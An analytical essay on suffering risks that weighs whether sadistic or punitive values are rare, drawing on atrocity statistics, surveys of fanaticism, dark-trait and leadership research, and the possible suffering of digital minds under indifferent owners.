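People who aren't religious can also want somebody to suffer without end. Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist known for a compassionate view of human behaviour, opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of keeping Hitler alive, paralysed and in unceasing agony, though he insists he would never want to act on it. Althaus and his co-authors take the passage as a sign of how deep such feelings go. In their survey of people in six countries, a minority, including some atheists, endorsed creating a hell if none existed.

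A secular fanatic could direct the same feeling at "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries". Members of a movement may also compete to prove their loyalty in a "purity spiral". Anyone who proposes a mild penalty then looks like a sympathiser, so penalties get harsher and more people count as enemies. Althaus and his co-authors point to the Terror in revolutionary France and Mao's Cultural Revolution. They speculate that such a spiral could continue after total victory, when no real enemies were left.

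But one man's fantasy about Hitler concerns the worst offender anybody can think of, and it doesn't follow that people would want the same for a shopkeeper whose class they distrust. Secular fanatics have also mostly talked about getting rid of their enemies. In a toast in 1937, Stalin promised to destroy everyone who threatened the unity of the state, together with their kin. A Bolshevik newspaper in 1918 called for floods of bourgeois blood. Nazi ideology required the elimination of the Jews. These are threats of extermination, and people who have been killed can no longer suffer. Purity spirals have also tended to end, partly because the people who drive them become victims, as Robespierre did when he was guillotined.

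### Fanaticism in two centuries of mass killing

Althaus and his co-authors support their fears with a list of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. They consider fanaticism a major driver of eight, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, in which a self-proclaimed messiah waged a holy war against "demons", and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The other two are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, driven mainly by greed, and the First World War, driven mainly by competition between states.

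They began with 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten worst account for 181 million (68%). They then classified all events with more than 500,000 deaths by motive and type of regime. Fanatical actors caused 174 million of those deaths (69%) and non-fanatical actors caused 40 million (16%), with about 15% in neither group. Totalitarian regimes caused 60% of the deaths and democracies less than 3%.

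The list depends on several choices, most of which the essay discusses. It covers only intentional killing, because the question is what people want. This excludes the famines of British India and of Mao's Great Leap Forward, each of which killed roughly 30 million people, but includes the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s, which Stalin appears to have made worse on purpose. The list omits the Atlantic and Arab slave trades because most of their victims died before 1800. The totals for the Taiping Rebellion and another nineteenth-century Chinese revolt include deaths from hunger and disease, and perhaps half of the victims died by direct violence. The Second World War appears as three entries, so the eight fanatical cases are not eight independent pieces of evidence. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduce the eight to seven. None of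 these changes would overturn the finding that fanatics had a part in most of the killing.

The label "fanatical" is a bigger problem. Anyone who organises a mass killing meets one part of the definition, readiness to use any means, but the other two parts are matters of judgment. A sociologist who commented on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* brought up the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, in which anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement from Western governments that saw themselves as rational and liberal. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism had driven the massacres and that the United States had betrayed its own principles. Another commenter compared this reply to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, since Marxists also say that Stalin betrayed Marxist principles. The co-author answered that liberal states commit atrocities by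 evading their own safeguards, whereas a one-party state has removed its safeguards by design.

That may be a fair defence of liberalism, but it makes the statistics less informative. If anti-communist killers count as fanatics, and the essay finds some fanaticism even in the Congo and the First World War, then nearly all mass killers would qualify. The list also contains no fanatical movements that killed nobody, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a fanatical movement is to commit an atrocity.

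Research using other methods partly supports this reply. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, used data from 1800 to 2020 and found that all three were associated with atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. However, in his model the killers' goal is territory, and their sense of "us" and "them" affects how they treat the people in their way. Hatred may make the killing easier, but they still kill to gain land.

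The political scientist Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, also thinks that ideology is essential to explaining mass killing, but he argues that utopian goals and extraordinary hatreds matter less than familiar ideas about security, which "hardliners" push to extremes. He identifies six ideas that make civilians look like proper targets: that they are dangerous, that they are guilty of serious crimes, that they are not really part of the community, that killing them is dutiful and soldierly, that it will bring great benefits later, and that there is no alternative. Only the belief in the victims' guilt is punitive. Most of the others are reasons to regard killing as useful or necessary, and a ruler who killed for those reasons would have no motive to continue once he felt safe.

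All of these data concern deaths, which the essay chose because they are easier to count than suffering. It acknowledges that a regime can cause enormous misery while killing comparatively few people, as in North Korea. But the rarity argument is about the desire for others to suffer, and even a perfect list of fanatical massacres would mainly show that many people have been willing to kill those they hate.

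### Up to a billion fanatics

Althaus and his co-authors estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people today, or 6 to 12% of the world's population, could reasonably count as ideological fanatics. They got this range by adding up four groups and allowing for overlap.

| Group | Estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million | Surveys in the United States on Christian dominion over society, and in 19 African countries on violence in defence of Christianity |
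| Radical Muslims | about 400 million | Surveys on the death penalty for leaving Islam and on suicide bombing |
| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | Very sparse data |
| Radical communists and far left | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25% of Chinese Communist Party members are true believers, plus smaller movements |

Gallup surveys from 2008 to 2010 independently imply a figure of similar size, about 760 million adults who thought it was sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians. The authors call their own numbers rough approximations. Most of the surveys are ten to twenty years old, and people may claim to support violence they would never commit, or hide support they feel.

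Support for violence is used here as a proxy for all three parts of fanaticism, on the assumption that people endorse violence against a group only if they are confident that it deserves punishment. That assumption is weak, because somebody may think that bombing civilians is sometimes justified because it could end an occupation, and still regret every death. Most supporters of the death penalty for apostasy may want to deter people from leaving the faith. Part of the American evidence isn't about violence. About a fifth of adults agree that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society, but they could mean anything from voting to establishing a theocracy.

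The proxy also misses people who oppose violence but want others to suffer. A pacifist may firmly believe that unbelievers deserve eternal torment and be glad that they will get it. His punitive values are stronger than those of many supporters of political violence. So the estimate of up to a billion could be far too high or too low as a count of people who want others to suffer. Surveys with direct questions about suffering are better evidence.

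A skeptic can add that most fanatics have little power. Althaus and his co-authors name Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together these have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output.

### Pain as an end and pain as a tool

We have to look at torture rather than killing to find out whether past regimes wanted suffering for its own sake. Althaus and his co-authors mention the Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag, Mao's labour camps and Tuol Sleng, the Khmer Rouge's secret prison in Phnom Penh. They accept that these served to deter, extract information and control society. But the suffering often seemed to exceed what these purposes required, which they take as a sign that the people in charge also wanted retribution.

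We can apply the test of the prisoner and the painkiller by asking whether the torturers would have minded if the pain had stopped and everything else had stayed the same. During the Great Purge of the 1930s, Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to invented treason, and then shot them. The confessions were worthless as information, but they let the regime present its victims as conspirators. Once the police had a signature, they had no more use for the pain and ended it. If they had wanted their prisoners to suffer for as long as possible, they would have kept torturing them after they signed.

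The historian David Chandler describes a similar practice at Tuol Sleng in *Voices from S-21* (1999). According to a manual there, interrogators were to hurt prisoners to get answers, not out of anger or for their own satisfaction. The staff then killed nearly everyone who had confessed. A skeptic will note that the written purpose of the pain was to get answers, not to make prisoners suffer. But superiors seldom forbid things that nobody is doing, so the warning suggests that some interrogators did act out of anger or for satisfaction.

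Much of the suffering in the Gulag had no purpose. Anne Applebaum concludes in *Gulag: A History* (2003) that the people who built the camps did so mainly for economic reasons. Prisoners starved and froze because the authorities cared about timber and gold and hardly at all about the people who produced them. Individual guards were cruel, and officials believed that "enemies of the people" deserved little better, but the planners would have been glad to have warmer, better-fed prisoners who cut more timber.

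The Inquisition gives stronger evidence of punitive values. Inquisitors tortured suspects mostly to obtain confessions, as secular courts of the time also did, but burning came after the case was over. When condemned heretics repented at the stake, executioners commonly strangled them before lighting the fire. A sadist would have had no reason to show this mercy. Somebody who thought that only the unrepentant deserved the flames would have had a reason, and so would somebody who used the flames to get a public act of repentance. Many inquisitors probably had both motives.

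A general weakness of the argument from excess is that an outsider may judge how much cruelty a purpose required differently from the people who ordered it. Leader Maynard observes that mass killings are almost always wildly disproportionate to any real threat and sometimes disastrous for those who order them. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it badly weakened when Germany invaded, and the Guatemalan army's massacres of Maya villagers drove survivors to join the guerrillas. In his view, the perpetrators still believed that the violence was to their advantage. Excess can therefore come from paranoia, or from calculation, since terror works better when nobody knows where it will stop. ISIS filmed its fighters burning prisoners alive and distributed the footage, as we would expect if the audience mattered at least as much as the victim.

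Better evidence would be a case in which people hurt victims who had nothing left to give, and did so only for the sake of what would happen to those victims. At least one case may qualify. According to a 2023 IranWire report that Althaus and his co-authors cite, a former Iranian official said that virgin prisoners were raped so that they would not go to paradise. Intimidation may also have been a motive. But if the official's account is right, the aim was to affect the women's fate after death, and no interrogator or planner could gain anything from that.

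Psychologists who study perpetrators agree with the skeptic that sadism is rare. Leader Maynard reports that organisations which carry out mass killing sometimes go to great lengths to keep sadists out, and that most killers are psychologically ordinary. Roy Baumeister, in *Evil* (1997), traces cruelty to material gain, wounded pride, idealism and sadism, and considers sadism the least common of the four. Alan Fiske and Tage Rai, in *Virtuous Violence* (2014), argue that most people who hurt others feel they are doing right.

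Fiske and Rai think that moral feeling is a normal cause of violence rather than a protection against it, which seems to support the critics of the rarity argument. But they also think that people use violence to regulate relationships, for example to restore respect or enforce obedience. A father who beats his disobedient son may believe that the boy deserves it and still stop when the boy apologises. Such violence is morally motivated but is also a means to an end, so even a very high rate of it would not show that many people want suffering for its own sake.

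Althaus and his co-authors' answer does not depend on how much past cruelty was punitive. A sufficiently advanced civilization would no longer need forced labour or confessions, so cruelty as a tool should become rarer, and what powerful people want for its own sake should matter more. A punitive motive that was minor in the Gulag could then be the main one left. The skeptic can reply that regimes have often had helpless enemies from whom they needed nothing more, and usually killed them. But a prisoner kept alive needs food, guards and a cell, and his body gives out under torture, so we cannot infer from a quick execution what his captors would have chosen if they could have kept him in pain without effort or expense.

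## The reply that ruthless people are more likely to gain power

Most people who would like to see an enemy suffer never get to decide what happens to him, so the wishes of the rulers, generals and police chiefs who do decide count for far more. The second premise of the rarity argument is that people who want others to suffer have no more power than anyone else. Critics reply that the struggle for power favours ruthless people, and that ruthless people are more often cruel. If so, the wish to see others suffer could be rare in the population and still fairly common among rulers.

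### How a rare trait becomes common at the top

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1% of people have a trait that makes them ten times as likely to reach a top position. In a country of a million people, 10,000 have the trait and 990,000 do not. If one in a hundred people with the trait and one in a thousand without it reach the top, there will be 100 leaders with the trait and 990 without it. People with the trait then hold 100 of the 1,090 top positions, or about 9%.

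In the formula *f* × *k* × *q*, *f* would be 1% and *k* would be about 9, instead of the 1 the skeptic assumes. The chance that at least one of ten unconnected leaders had the trait would be 62%, compared with 10% if the trait were no more common among leaders than among everybody else.

The result depends heavily on the assumed factor of ten. With a factor of two, people with the trait would hold 2% of top positions, and with a factor of a hundred they would hold half. *What is malevolence?*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that some environments, such as the leadership of North Korea, may select so strongly for bad character that its frequency in the population barely matters.

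### Why malevolent people might seek and win power

Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) started most of this discussion. They call someone malevolent who is very high in at least some of four "dark traits". Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and need admiration. Machiavellian people manipulate others to get ahead. Psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and are often bold and impulsive. Sadists enjoy causing pain. Mild forms of these traits are common, but few people would kill their former friends to strengthen their position.

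Althaus and Baumann consider Stalin, Hitler and Mao clear cases of malevolence. They also list Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Pol Pot, Ceaușescu and the first two Kims of North Korea as dictators with elevated dark traits. They add, more tentatively, that people with these traits may also be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

Part of their explanation is that narcissists and Machiavellians are often obsessed with power or fame, so they compete for positions that a more contented person would not want. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study by Houston in which people high in any of the four traits were more strongly motivated to gain power, especially narcissists and psychopaths.

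Ruthless people can also be better at gaining power. Where there is no rule of law, a politician who is reluctant to murder or betray his rivals is at a serious disadvantage. Malevolent people can also be hard to recognise. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Harry Truman met Stalin and got the impression that he would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that statesmen may say such things for political reasons, but many intellectuals with no alliance to protect also admired these dictators.

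Many psychopaths ruin their own prospects, and they end up in prison or homeless more often than other people do. A standard checklist for psychopathy includes cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt. It also includes impulsiveness, sudden anger and a lack of realistic goals, which can make it harder to gain power. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who have the first group of traits without the second, because such people can plan for decades and have no reason ever to see a psychiatrist.

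Critics of this explanation can point to circumstances and ideas instead of personality. Althaus and Baumann agree that fanatical ideologies have probably affected history much more than the personalities of individual leaders. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. Althaus and Baumann also accept that power may corrupt people who started out decent. That would also weaken the rarity argument, since rulers would then be crueller than the population even if cruel people were no more likely to gain power.

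Althaus and Baumann also name some autocrats who seem to have had better characters: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. Two of these men did not have to compete for power. Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, and the emperor Antoninus Pius had adopted Marcus Aurelius. This fits a footnote in which Althaus and Baumann remark that if a country filled its offices by inheritance or by lot, malevolent people would be only as common among its officials as in the population. But Atatürk, Gorbachev and Lee all rose through hard political competition, so competition doesn't always reward the worst candidate.

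### Diagnosing dead dictators

No psychologist ever tested Hitler, Stalin or Mao. We know about their personalities from witnesses and biographers, some of whom are unreliable on the points that matter here.

The most vivid evidence that Hitler was a sadist concerns the officers who tried to kill him in July 1944. On his instructions, executioners hanged them with piano wire while a camera recorded their deaths. According to Albert Speer, his armaments minister, Hitler loved the film and had it shown over and over. But Speer had served twenty years for war crimes and had a strong motive to stress how monstrous Hitler was. The claim that Mao took pleasure in watching torture comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday. Many China specialists consider the book one-sided, and Gregor Benton and Lin Chun collected their criticisms in *Was Mao Really a Monster?* (2009).

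Even if Speer told the truth, the story does not show that Hitler was a sadist in the sense used here. The victims had tried to kill him, and he regarded them as traitors, so he may have enjoyed their deaths as revenge. This makes little difference to the rarity argument, because he still seems to have wanted their agony for its own sake. Watching the film again in private, unlike executing them, could not deter others.

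Hindsight is a more general problem. As Althaus and Baumann point out, historians and journalists probably notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. A fairer test would have psychologists rate accounts of many politicians' early lives without knowing who the politicians were or what they later did.

We would also need to look at people who competed for power and lost. Stalin was ruthless, but Trotsky, whom he defeated, had defended terror in print. If everyone near the top of the Bolshevik party was ruthless, ruthlessness may have been necessary to get that far, but it can't explain why Stalin beat the others.

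The historical cases therefore show only that people who were at least very callous, and in some cases probably cruel, have gained absolute power several times in the past century. The cases don't show whether such people are twice or a hundred times as likely as others to gain it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short assessment for people choosing careers, likewise treats Hitler and Stalin as plausible precedents but says it is unclear how large the problem is compared with other problems.

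### Psychopaths and bullies at work

Psychologists have much better data on ordinary workplaces. *What is malevolence?* reports a 2021 meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues, who combined 16 samples with 11,497 adults in total. They estimated that 4.5% of the general population are psychopaths (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). In samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives, the figure was 12.9%. Taken at face value, this means psychopaths are about three times as likely as other people to belong to such groups. However, the estimates depend a lot on the test used. With the strictest test, which gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, the estimated rate in the general population is only 1.2%.

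*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), a meta-analysis of 92 samples, found that psychopathic tendencies correlated weakly and positively with becoming a leader, and weakly and negatively with being an effective one. Psychopathic leaders were also moderately worse at inspiring the people under them. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite.

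Two details further weaken the finding as evidence of a general advantage. Landay and Harms write in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the tendency to become leaders appeared among men, while raters judged psychopathic women to be less effective leaders. According to *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, the correlation held for measures such as the number of leadership positions a person had held, but not for measures such as whether colleagues saw the person as an informal leader, so psychopathic people may be better at getting appointed than at getting others to follow them.

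Even a weak correlation between a trait and gaining power can affect who reaches the highest positions. Suppose that the trait and success in gaining power both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.1. The 1% of people highest in the trait would then fill about 2% of the positions that one person in a hundred reaches, and about 3% of those that one in a million reaches. With a correlation of 0.2, they would fill nearly 9% of the one-in-a-million positions, about the same as in the example with the factor of ten. This assumes that the relation found among managers stays the same all the way up to heads of state, which nobody has tested. It might not, because managers can be disciplined for brutality in ways that dictators can't.

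Most studies of this kind measure personality and rank at the same time, so they can't distinguish people who rose because they were ruthless from people who became ruthless after they rose. Anderson, Sharps and Soto (2020) avoided this problem in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*. In two preregistered studies, they measured how disagreeable participants were before starting work and how much power those participants had in their organisations about 14 years later. Selfish, aggressive and manipulative people had gained no more power than others. Anderson told Carrier Management (2020) that this was true even in "dog-eat-dog" organisations.

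Their explanation is that such people gain something by dominating others and lose about as much by treating them badly. Anderson acknowledged in Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly apply to electoral politics, but he thought that disagreeable politicians might also struggle to keep the allies they need. This is a good point about parliaments, but it is less reassuring about a regime whose leader can keep allies by frightening them.

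Narcissists seem to do better. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that they were more likely to become leaders but no more effective in the role. Their advantage came from extraversion, a trait many kind people share. A newer meta-analysis of Machiavellianism, by Marbut and colleagues, is much larger, with 163 samples and 510,925 participants, according to PsyPost's *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*. Its 15 outcomes, such as leadership style, effectiveness and the well-being of followers, mostly concern how Machiavellian leaders behave in office, so it provides less evidence about how they got there.

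Together, the workplace studies suggest that dark traits give people a small advantage at most, and perhaps none. These findings are compatible with a factor of two or three but hard to reconcile with a factor of ten.

### Candidates for political office

Evidence from politics is more relevant, but thinner. In *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022) surveyed candidates in six German state elections in 2021 and 2022, including many from small parties, and got 1,632 usable responses. The candidates rated their agreement with six statements, such as "People who mess with me always regret it", from 1 to 5.

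The candidates' average score was 2.5, which is 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students had scored on other questionnaires about the same general trait. Since the candidates' scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the gap is 0.7 to 1 standard deviations, which is large. But the students answered different questions, and some of the candidates' questions don't suit politicians well. For example, agreeing with "I want my rivals to fail" may be a sign of unusual hostility in a student, but it could be normal for a candidate who has just fought an election.

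The elected candidates scored slightly lower on dark traits than the losing candidates, by about 0.13 points, whereas they should have scored higher if these traits helped people win. The difference disappeared once Maier and colleagues took the candidates' basic personality traits into account. Sitting members of parliament scored no higher on dark traits than their challengers, although they were less likely to answer the survey. So if German politics selects for these traits, it does so through who decides to stand, and voters don't strengthen the effect.

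Experts who rate famous politicians from a distance give them higher scores for dark traits. Maier and colleagues cite a study by Nai of 49 leading candidates from 22 countries, who averaged 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to 3.6 on the German scale. National leaders may be worse than candidates for a state parliament, or politicians may describe themselves more honestly in private than their critics describe them. Althaus and Baumann say that experts also rate autocratic politicians higher on these traits than other politicians, but warn that these experts may be biased.

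None of this research measures how much leaders enjoy or want suffering. Maier and colleagues wrote in 2022 that everyday sadism might be relevant to politicians but that nobody had yet studied it in them. None of their own six statements is about taking pleasure in pain. The closest is about having accepted some small harm to punish someone "who deserved it", which is punitive, but it is only one item in a total score. Anderson and colleagues measured selfishness and aggression, and Landay and colleagues measured psychopathy, which involves not caring about other people's pain.

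This gap would be hard to fill. Psychologists can test students for sadism in a laboratory, but they can't get presidents to take part, and a clever sadist who wanted to become president would lie on a questionnaire. Some early studies linked sadism with a desire for dominance and status, but *What is malevolence?* cautions that this may be because sadists also tend to have other dark traits, or because of how the researchers defined sadism. If a questionnaire counts the wish to dominate as part of sadism, people who score high on it will inevitably be more likely to want power.

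### Fanatics in coups and revolutions

Elections in a stable democracy may filter out some dangerous people. But in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors argue that most ideological fanatics who came to power did so by leading coups or revolutions, as Lenin, Mao and the Iranian revolutionaries did. Hitler gained office legally after a failed coup in 1923, but he still relied on terror to destroy German democracy.

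Fanatics have several advantages in a violent struggle. They are certain that they are right and despise compromise, so they are more willing to start a fight. Many will die for the cause, and their loyalty to each other helps them act together against divided and self-interested opponents. They use propaganda and terror without hesitation. Their threats are also more credible, because a leader who seems to welcome war doesn't appear to be bluffing.

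But the list of successful revolutionaries leaves out everyone who failed. Most fanatical groups never come close to governing a country, and many coups were led by officers who cared more about holding power than about creating a utopia. To estimate how much fanaticism helps, we would have to compare the success rates of fanatical and non-fanatical movements that tried to seize power. The essay doesn't do this, and it concedes that fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup.

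Fanatics also have serious disadvantages. They tend to see moderates as corrupt and rival fanatics as mortal enemies, so they find it hard to build broad coalitions. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. Dogmatic leaders also make bad decisions. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor united a reluctant America against Japan. The Nazis drove out many of their best scientists, and their nuclear programme suffered because they rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Democracies now produce about 75% of the world's economic output, and people who can choose where to live mostly move to open societies.

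These weaknesses harm a fanatical state more than they harm its ruler. Fanatical regimes have often let engineers and generals ignore the official doctrine when it got in the way of their work, and have stolen technology they couldn't develop. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and remained a superpower for decades. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and Hitler and the Khmer Rouge lost power only when foreign armies defeated them. Open societies may well win in the long run, but they have seldom been able to rescue a fanatic's subjects while he was in power.

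If revolutions do favour fanatics, this matters more for the rarity argument than an equal advantage for ruthless people would. A merely ruthless ruler could want almost anything, but a fanatic hates somebody and often uses this hatred to recruit followers. Many fanatics have only wanted their enemies dead or gone, however, so even this advantage would go to a broader group than people with punitive values.

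### Ruthless people are not always cruel

The main problem with this reply is that a contest for power rewards people who are willing to hurt others when it helps them win, but doesn't obviously reward wanting to hurt people when it doesn't help. In the example of the ruler and her prisoner, a ruthless ruler will keep him in a freezing cell for as long as he is a threat. Once he isn't, she has no reason to refuse him a painkiller, and she may let him go to save money on food.

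Althaus relied on this distinction when he answered the reader who had brought up the Mongols. He expects the worst future harm to come from fanatics and malevolent people rather than from "pure conquerors". He also thinks pure conquerors would be more open to compromise. An emperor who wants land or tribute can accept a bargain that gives him more of either.

A skeptic can therefore accept that ruthless people are overrepresented among rulers and still believe that very few rulers want suffering for its own sake. On this view, the second premise is true for cruelty, which is all the argument requires, even though it is false for ruthlessness.

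Calling all these people "malevolent" makes this harder to see. *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it. That definition covers both a torturer and an indifferent businessman, but evidence that indifferent businessmen get promoted is little evidence that torturers do. Wide and narrow definitions of sadism raise the same difficulty, except that here the broad label makes cruelty among the powerful look better documented than it is.

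Ruthless rulers may still use suffering as a means to other ends. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining. The rarity argument does not cover this separate danger.

### Whether cruelty comes along with ruthlessness

Critics reasonably reply that sadists can become more common among people in power even if nobody prefers them. Psychologists find that almost all dark traits correlate with each other, so a contest for power that selects for one of them will tend to select for the others.

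We can estimate the effect roughly by supposing that leaders are one standard deviation more ruthless than other people, which is about the largest gap that the German survey could support. If ruthlessness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, people as ruthless as the top 1% of the population would make up about 9% of leaders. If ruthlessness and sadism have a correlation of 0.5, and sadism has no separate effect on who gains power, leaders would be half a standard deviation more sadistic than average. People as sadistic as the top 1% would then make up about 3.4% of leaders, so selection for ruthlessness would increase the share of very sadistic leaders much less than the share of very ruthless ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the share of very sadistic leaders would be about 1.7%.

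The correlation may partly reflect how researchers describe the traits. Many researchers think a single "dark factor" underlies all of them, as general intelligence underlies success on different kinds of mental test. They describe this factor as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, even at others' expense "or even for the sake of harming others". People can therefore score high whether they would hurt a rival for money or for pleasure. Researchers who measured the two motives separately might find that they overlap less than the general factor suggests.

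The overlap may also be smaller among successful politicians than in the general population, because cruelty that serves no purpose makes enemies. A politician who can't resist humiliating his allies may not keep them long enough to gain power. The workplace findings of Anderson and colleagues suggest that treating others badly sets people back. If that holds in politics, political competition could reward ruthlessness and still weed out people who are cruel in public.

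However, the loss of allies would mainly weed out sadists with poor self-control. Althaus and Baumann think that the most dangerous people know they must hide what they are like, and have the patience and charm to do it. Many dictators presented themselves as selfless servants of the people while they were gaining power. A sadist who waited to act on his desires until nobody could remove him would lose few allies before then, and the people he ruled might not learn what he wanted until it was too late.

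## The reply that indifference is enough

The skeptics may be right that sadists are rare, that few people would want an enemy to suffer forever, and that rulers are no crueller than their subjects. A civilization run by such people could still be full of suffering if they gave no weight to the welfare of some of the beings in it. The indifferent ruler refused her only prisoner a painkiller because it cost a coin, and a civilization that spread through space might make the same choice about trillions of minds.

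### Beings as tools

An indifferent agent picks whichever method serves its goal best. For example, a company might choose between two kinds of digital mind to run its business. One kind is in constant distress and completes 100 tasks an hour, while the other is content and completes 99. If the company gives their welfare no weight, it will choose the distressed kind. It would choose the contented kind if that kind completed 101 tasks, so how the minds feel depends only on which design works better.

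Brauner and Grosse-Holz call beings in this position sentient "tools". Their examples include farm animals, insects that settlers release to make other planets habitable, robots that can feel, and simulated minds that serve science or entertainment. They consider digital minds especially important because, if such minds can feel, a civilization could create so many that its tools would greatly outnumber its powerful members. MacAskill likewise thinks that digital beings may one day far outnumber biological ones. He considers the possibility that people will own them as they own software today, and do what they wish with them.

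If the owners ignore their tools' welfare, they affect it only through side effects, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat as random. The outcome then depends on how the tools feel by default. Evolution may have made the default bad for animals. An animal runs away from pain but lingers over food, so it has less time to learn from pain, which may have to be more intense as a result. A single injury can also harm an animal's chances of having offspring far more than any single meal can improve them. Engineers designing a digital mind would not have to copy these features, so nobody knows what its default would be.

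Even if the average tool felt fine, there could still be an s-risk, because the happiness of some tools does not remove the suffering of others. If a civilization ran a quadrillion digital minds and one in a hundred was miserable, 10 trillion would be suffering, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.

### Where pain might be useful

An indifferent agent has no reason to cause suffering unless the suffering is useful to it or troublesome to avoid, so the reply depends on plausible cases of both.

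Work is the most obvious way indifference could cause suffering. DiGiovanni considers digital minds that have to do a civilization's computing, and compares them to slaves. He writes that, apart from corporal punishment, slaveholders generally did not intend the suffering they caused but allowed it because they gave their victims no moral consideration.

Suffering may also be useful for learning. Baumann infers from the evolution of pain in animals that learning might be more efficient with penalties as well as rewards. Engineers already train many programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives a higher or lower score for each. A sufficiently complex program trained this way might suffer when its score was low. When a reader of *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* suggested that suffering may be related to learning, West replied that he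 would be surprised if learning required it. But an engineer indifferent to suffering would use pain even if it only made learning slightly faster.

The suffering might also be hard to notice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes small programs inside a larger AI that might resemble the pain programs in our brains closely enough to suffer. Advanced AIs might run them everywhere, because whoever is in charge may care more about profit and power than about pity. Whether part of a program can suffer is even less certain than whether a whole digital mind can.

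Research could require suffering in a more direct way. DiGiovanni suggests that a civilization might simulate the evolution of life in great detail to predict what other civilizations are like before it meets them. If the simulated animals could feel, generation after generation would suffer from hunger and disease. The researchers might leave the pain in because removing it would make the simulation less accurate, or just because removing it would take time.

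The reader who told West about people playing a character among conscious companions added that the universe has room for so much computing that even a very small fraction of people taking up this hobby could cause an astronomical amount of suffering. Baumann points out that crowds used to enjoy gladiator fights and public executions, and that many people now enjoy films and games whose fictional violence has no victims. A player who only wants a convincing battle would be just as happy with characters that act hurt but feel nothing. He might still get characters that feel if these were easier to make and he never asked whether they could suffer.

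These are all guesses about technology that does not exist yet, but there is much firmer evidence that ordinary people will allow enormous suffering when it is useful to them, and factory farming is the standard example. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* explains that farmers used to let chickens outside part of the time because the birds otherwise developed vitamin D deficiencies. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep chickens indoors for life, and antibiotics let them pack the birds so tightly that the average chicken had a space about two-thirds the size of a sheet of paper. They did this to save money and had no wish to hurt chickens. One reader thought "greedy" described this better than West's "lazy", since rebuilding the housing took work. Many of the customers even have some concern for the animals. *Reasoned Politics* cites a 2017 American survey in which more than 80% of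 people agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, and more than 60% called factory farming one of the most important social issues. The survey is old, and agreeing with a statement takes little effort, but it suggests that mild concern does little when the cruel product is cheaper.

### What the reply leaves standing

A skeptic who argues that we can ignore astronomical suffering altogether because cruel values are rare has no good response to this. But the reply barely weakens the narrower claim that we can ignore the risk of somebody causing such suffering on purpose, because people who give it concede that cruel values are rare and worry about incidental s-risks instead of agential ones.

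Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who provide much of the case for rarity, also warn that side effects could be devastating if future agents are indifferent to beings we care about. They believe that war, slavery and factory farming have harmed their victims more than they have benefited the perpetrators. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* puts the chance that human space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%, an estimate one can accept without believing that a sadist will ever hold power. The estimate leaves out happiness and the effects of compromise between people with different values.

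The reply even weakens the case for agential s-risks in one respect. The other replies use historical suffering as evidence that cruel wishes are common or powerful, and the more of that suffering we attribute to indifference, the less of this evidence remains. For example, if the planners of the Gulag let prisoners freeze because they cared only about timber, those deaths are little evidence of punitive values.

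This doesn't settle which kind of s-risk is worse, because minds designed to suffer could still matter more than all the side effects, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue.

### How indifferent people could make deliberate cruelty more likely

Indifference also increases agential s-risks, because laws against cruelty depend on enough people objecting to it. In the formula *f* × *k* × *q*, an indifferent majority doesn't change the share of cruel agents (*f*), but it raises the fraction of their power that they manage to use (*q*).

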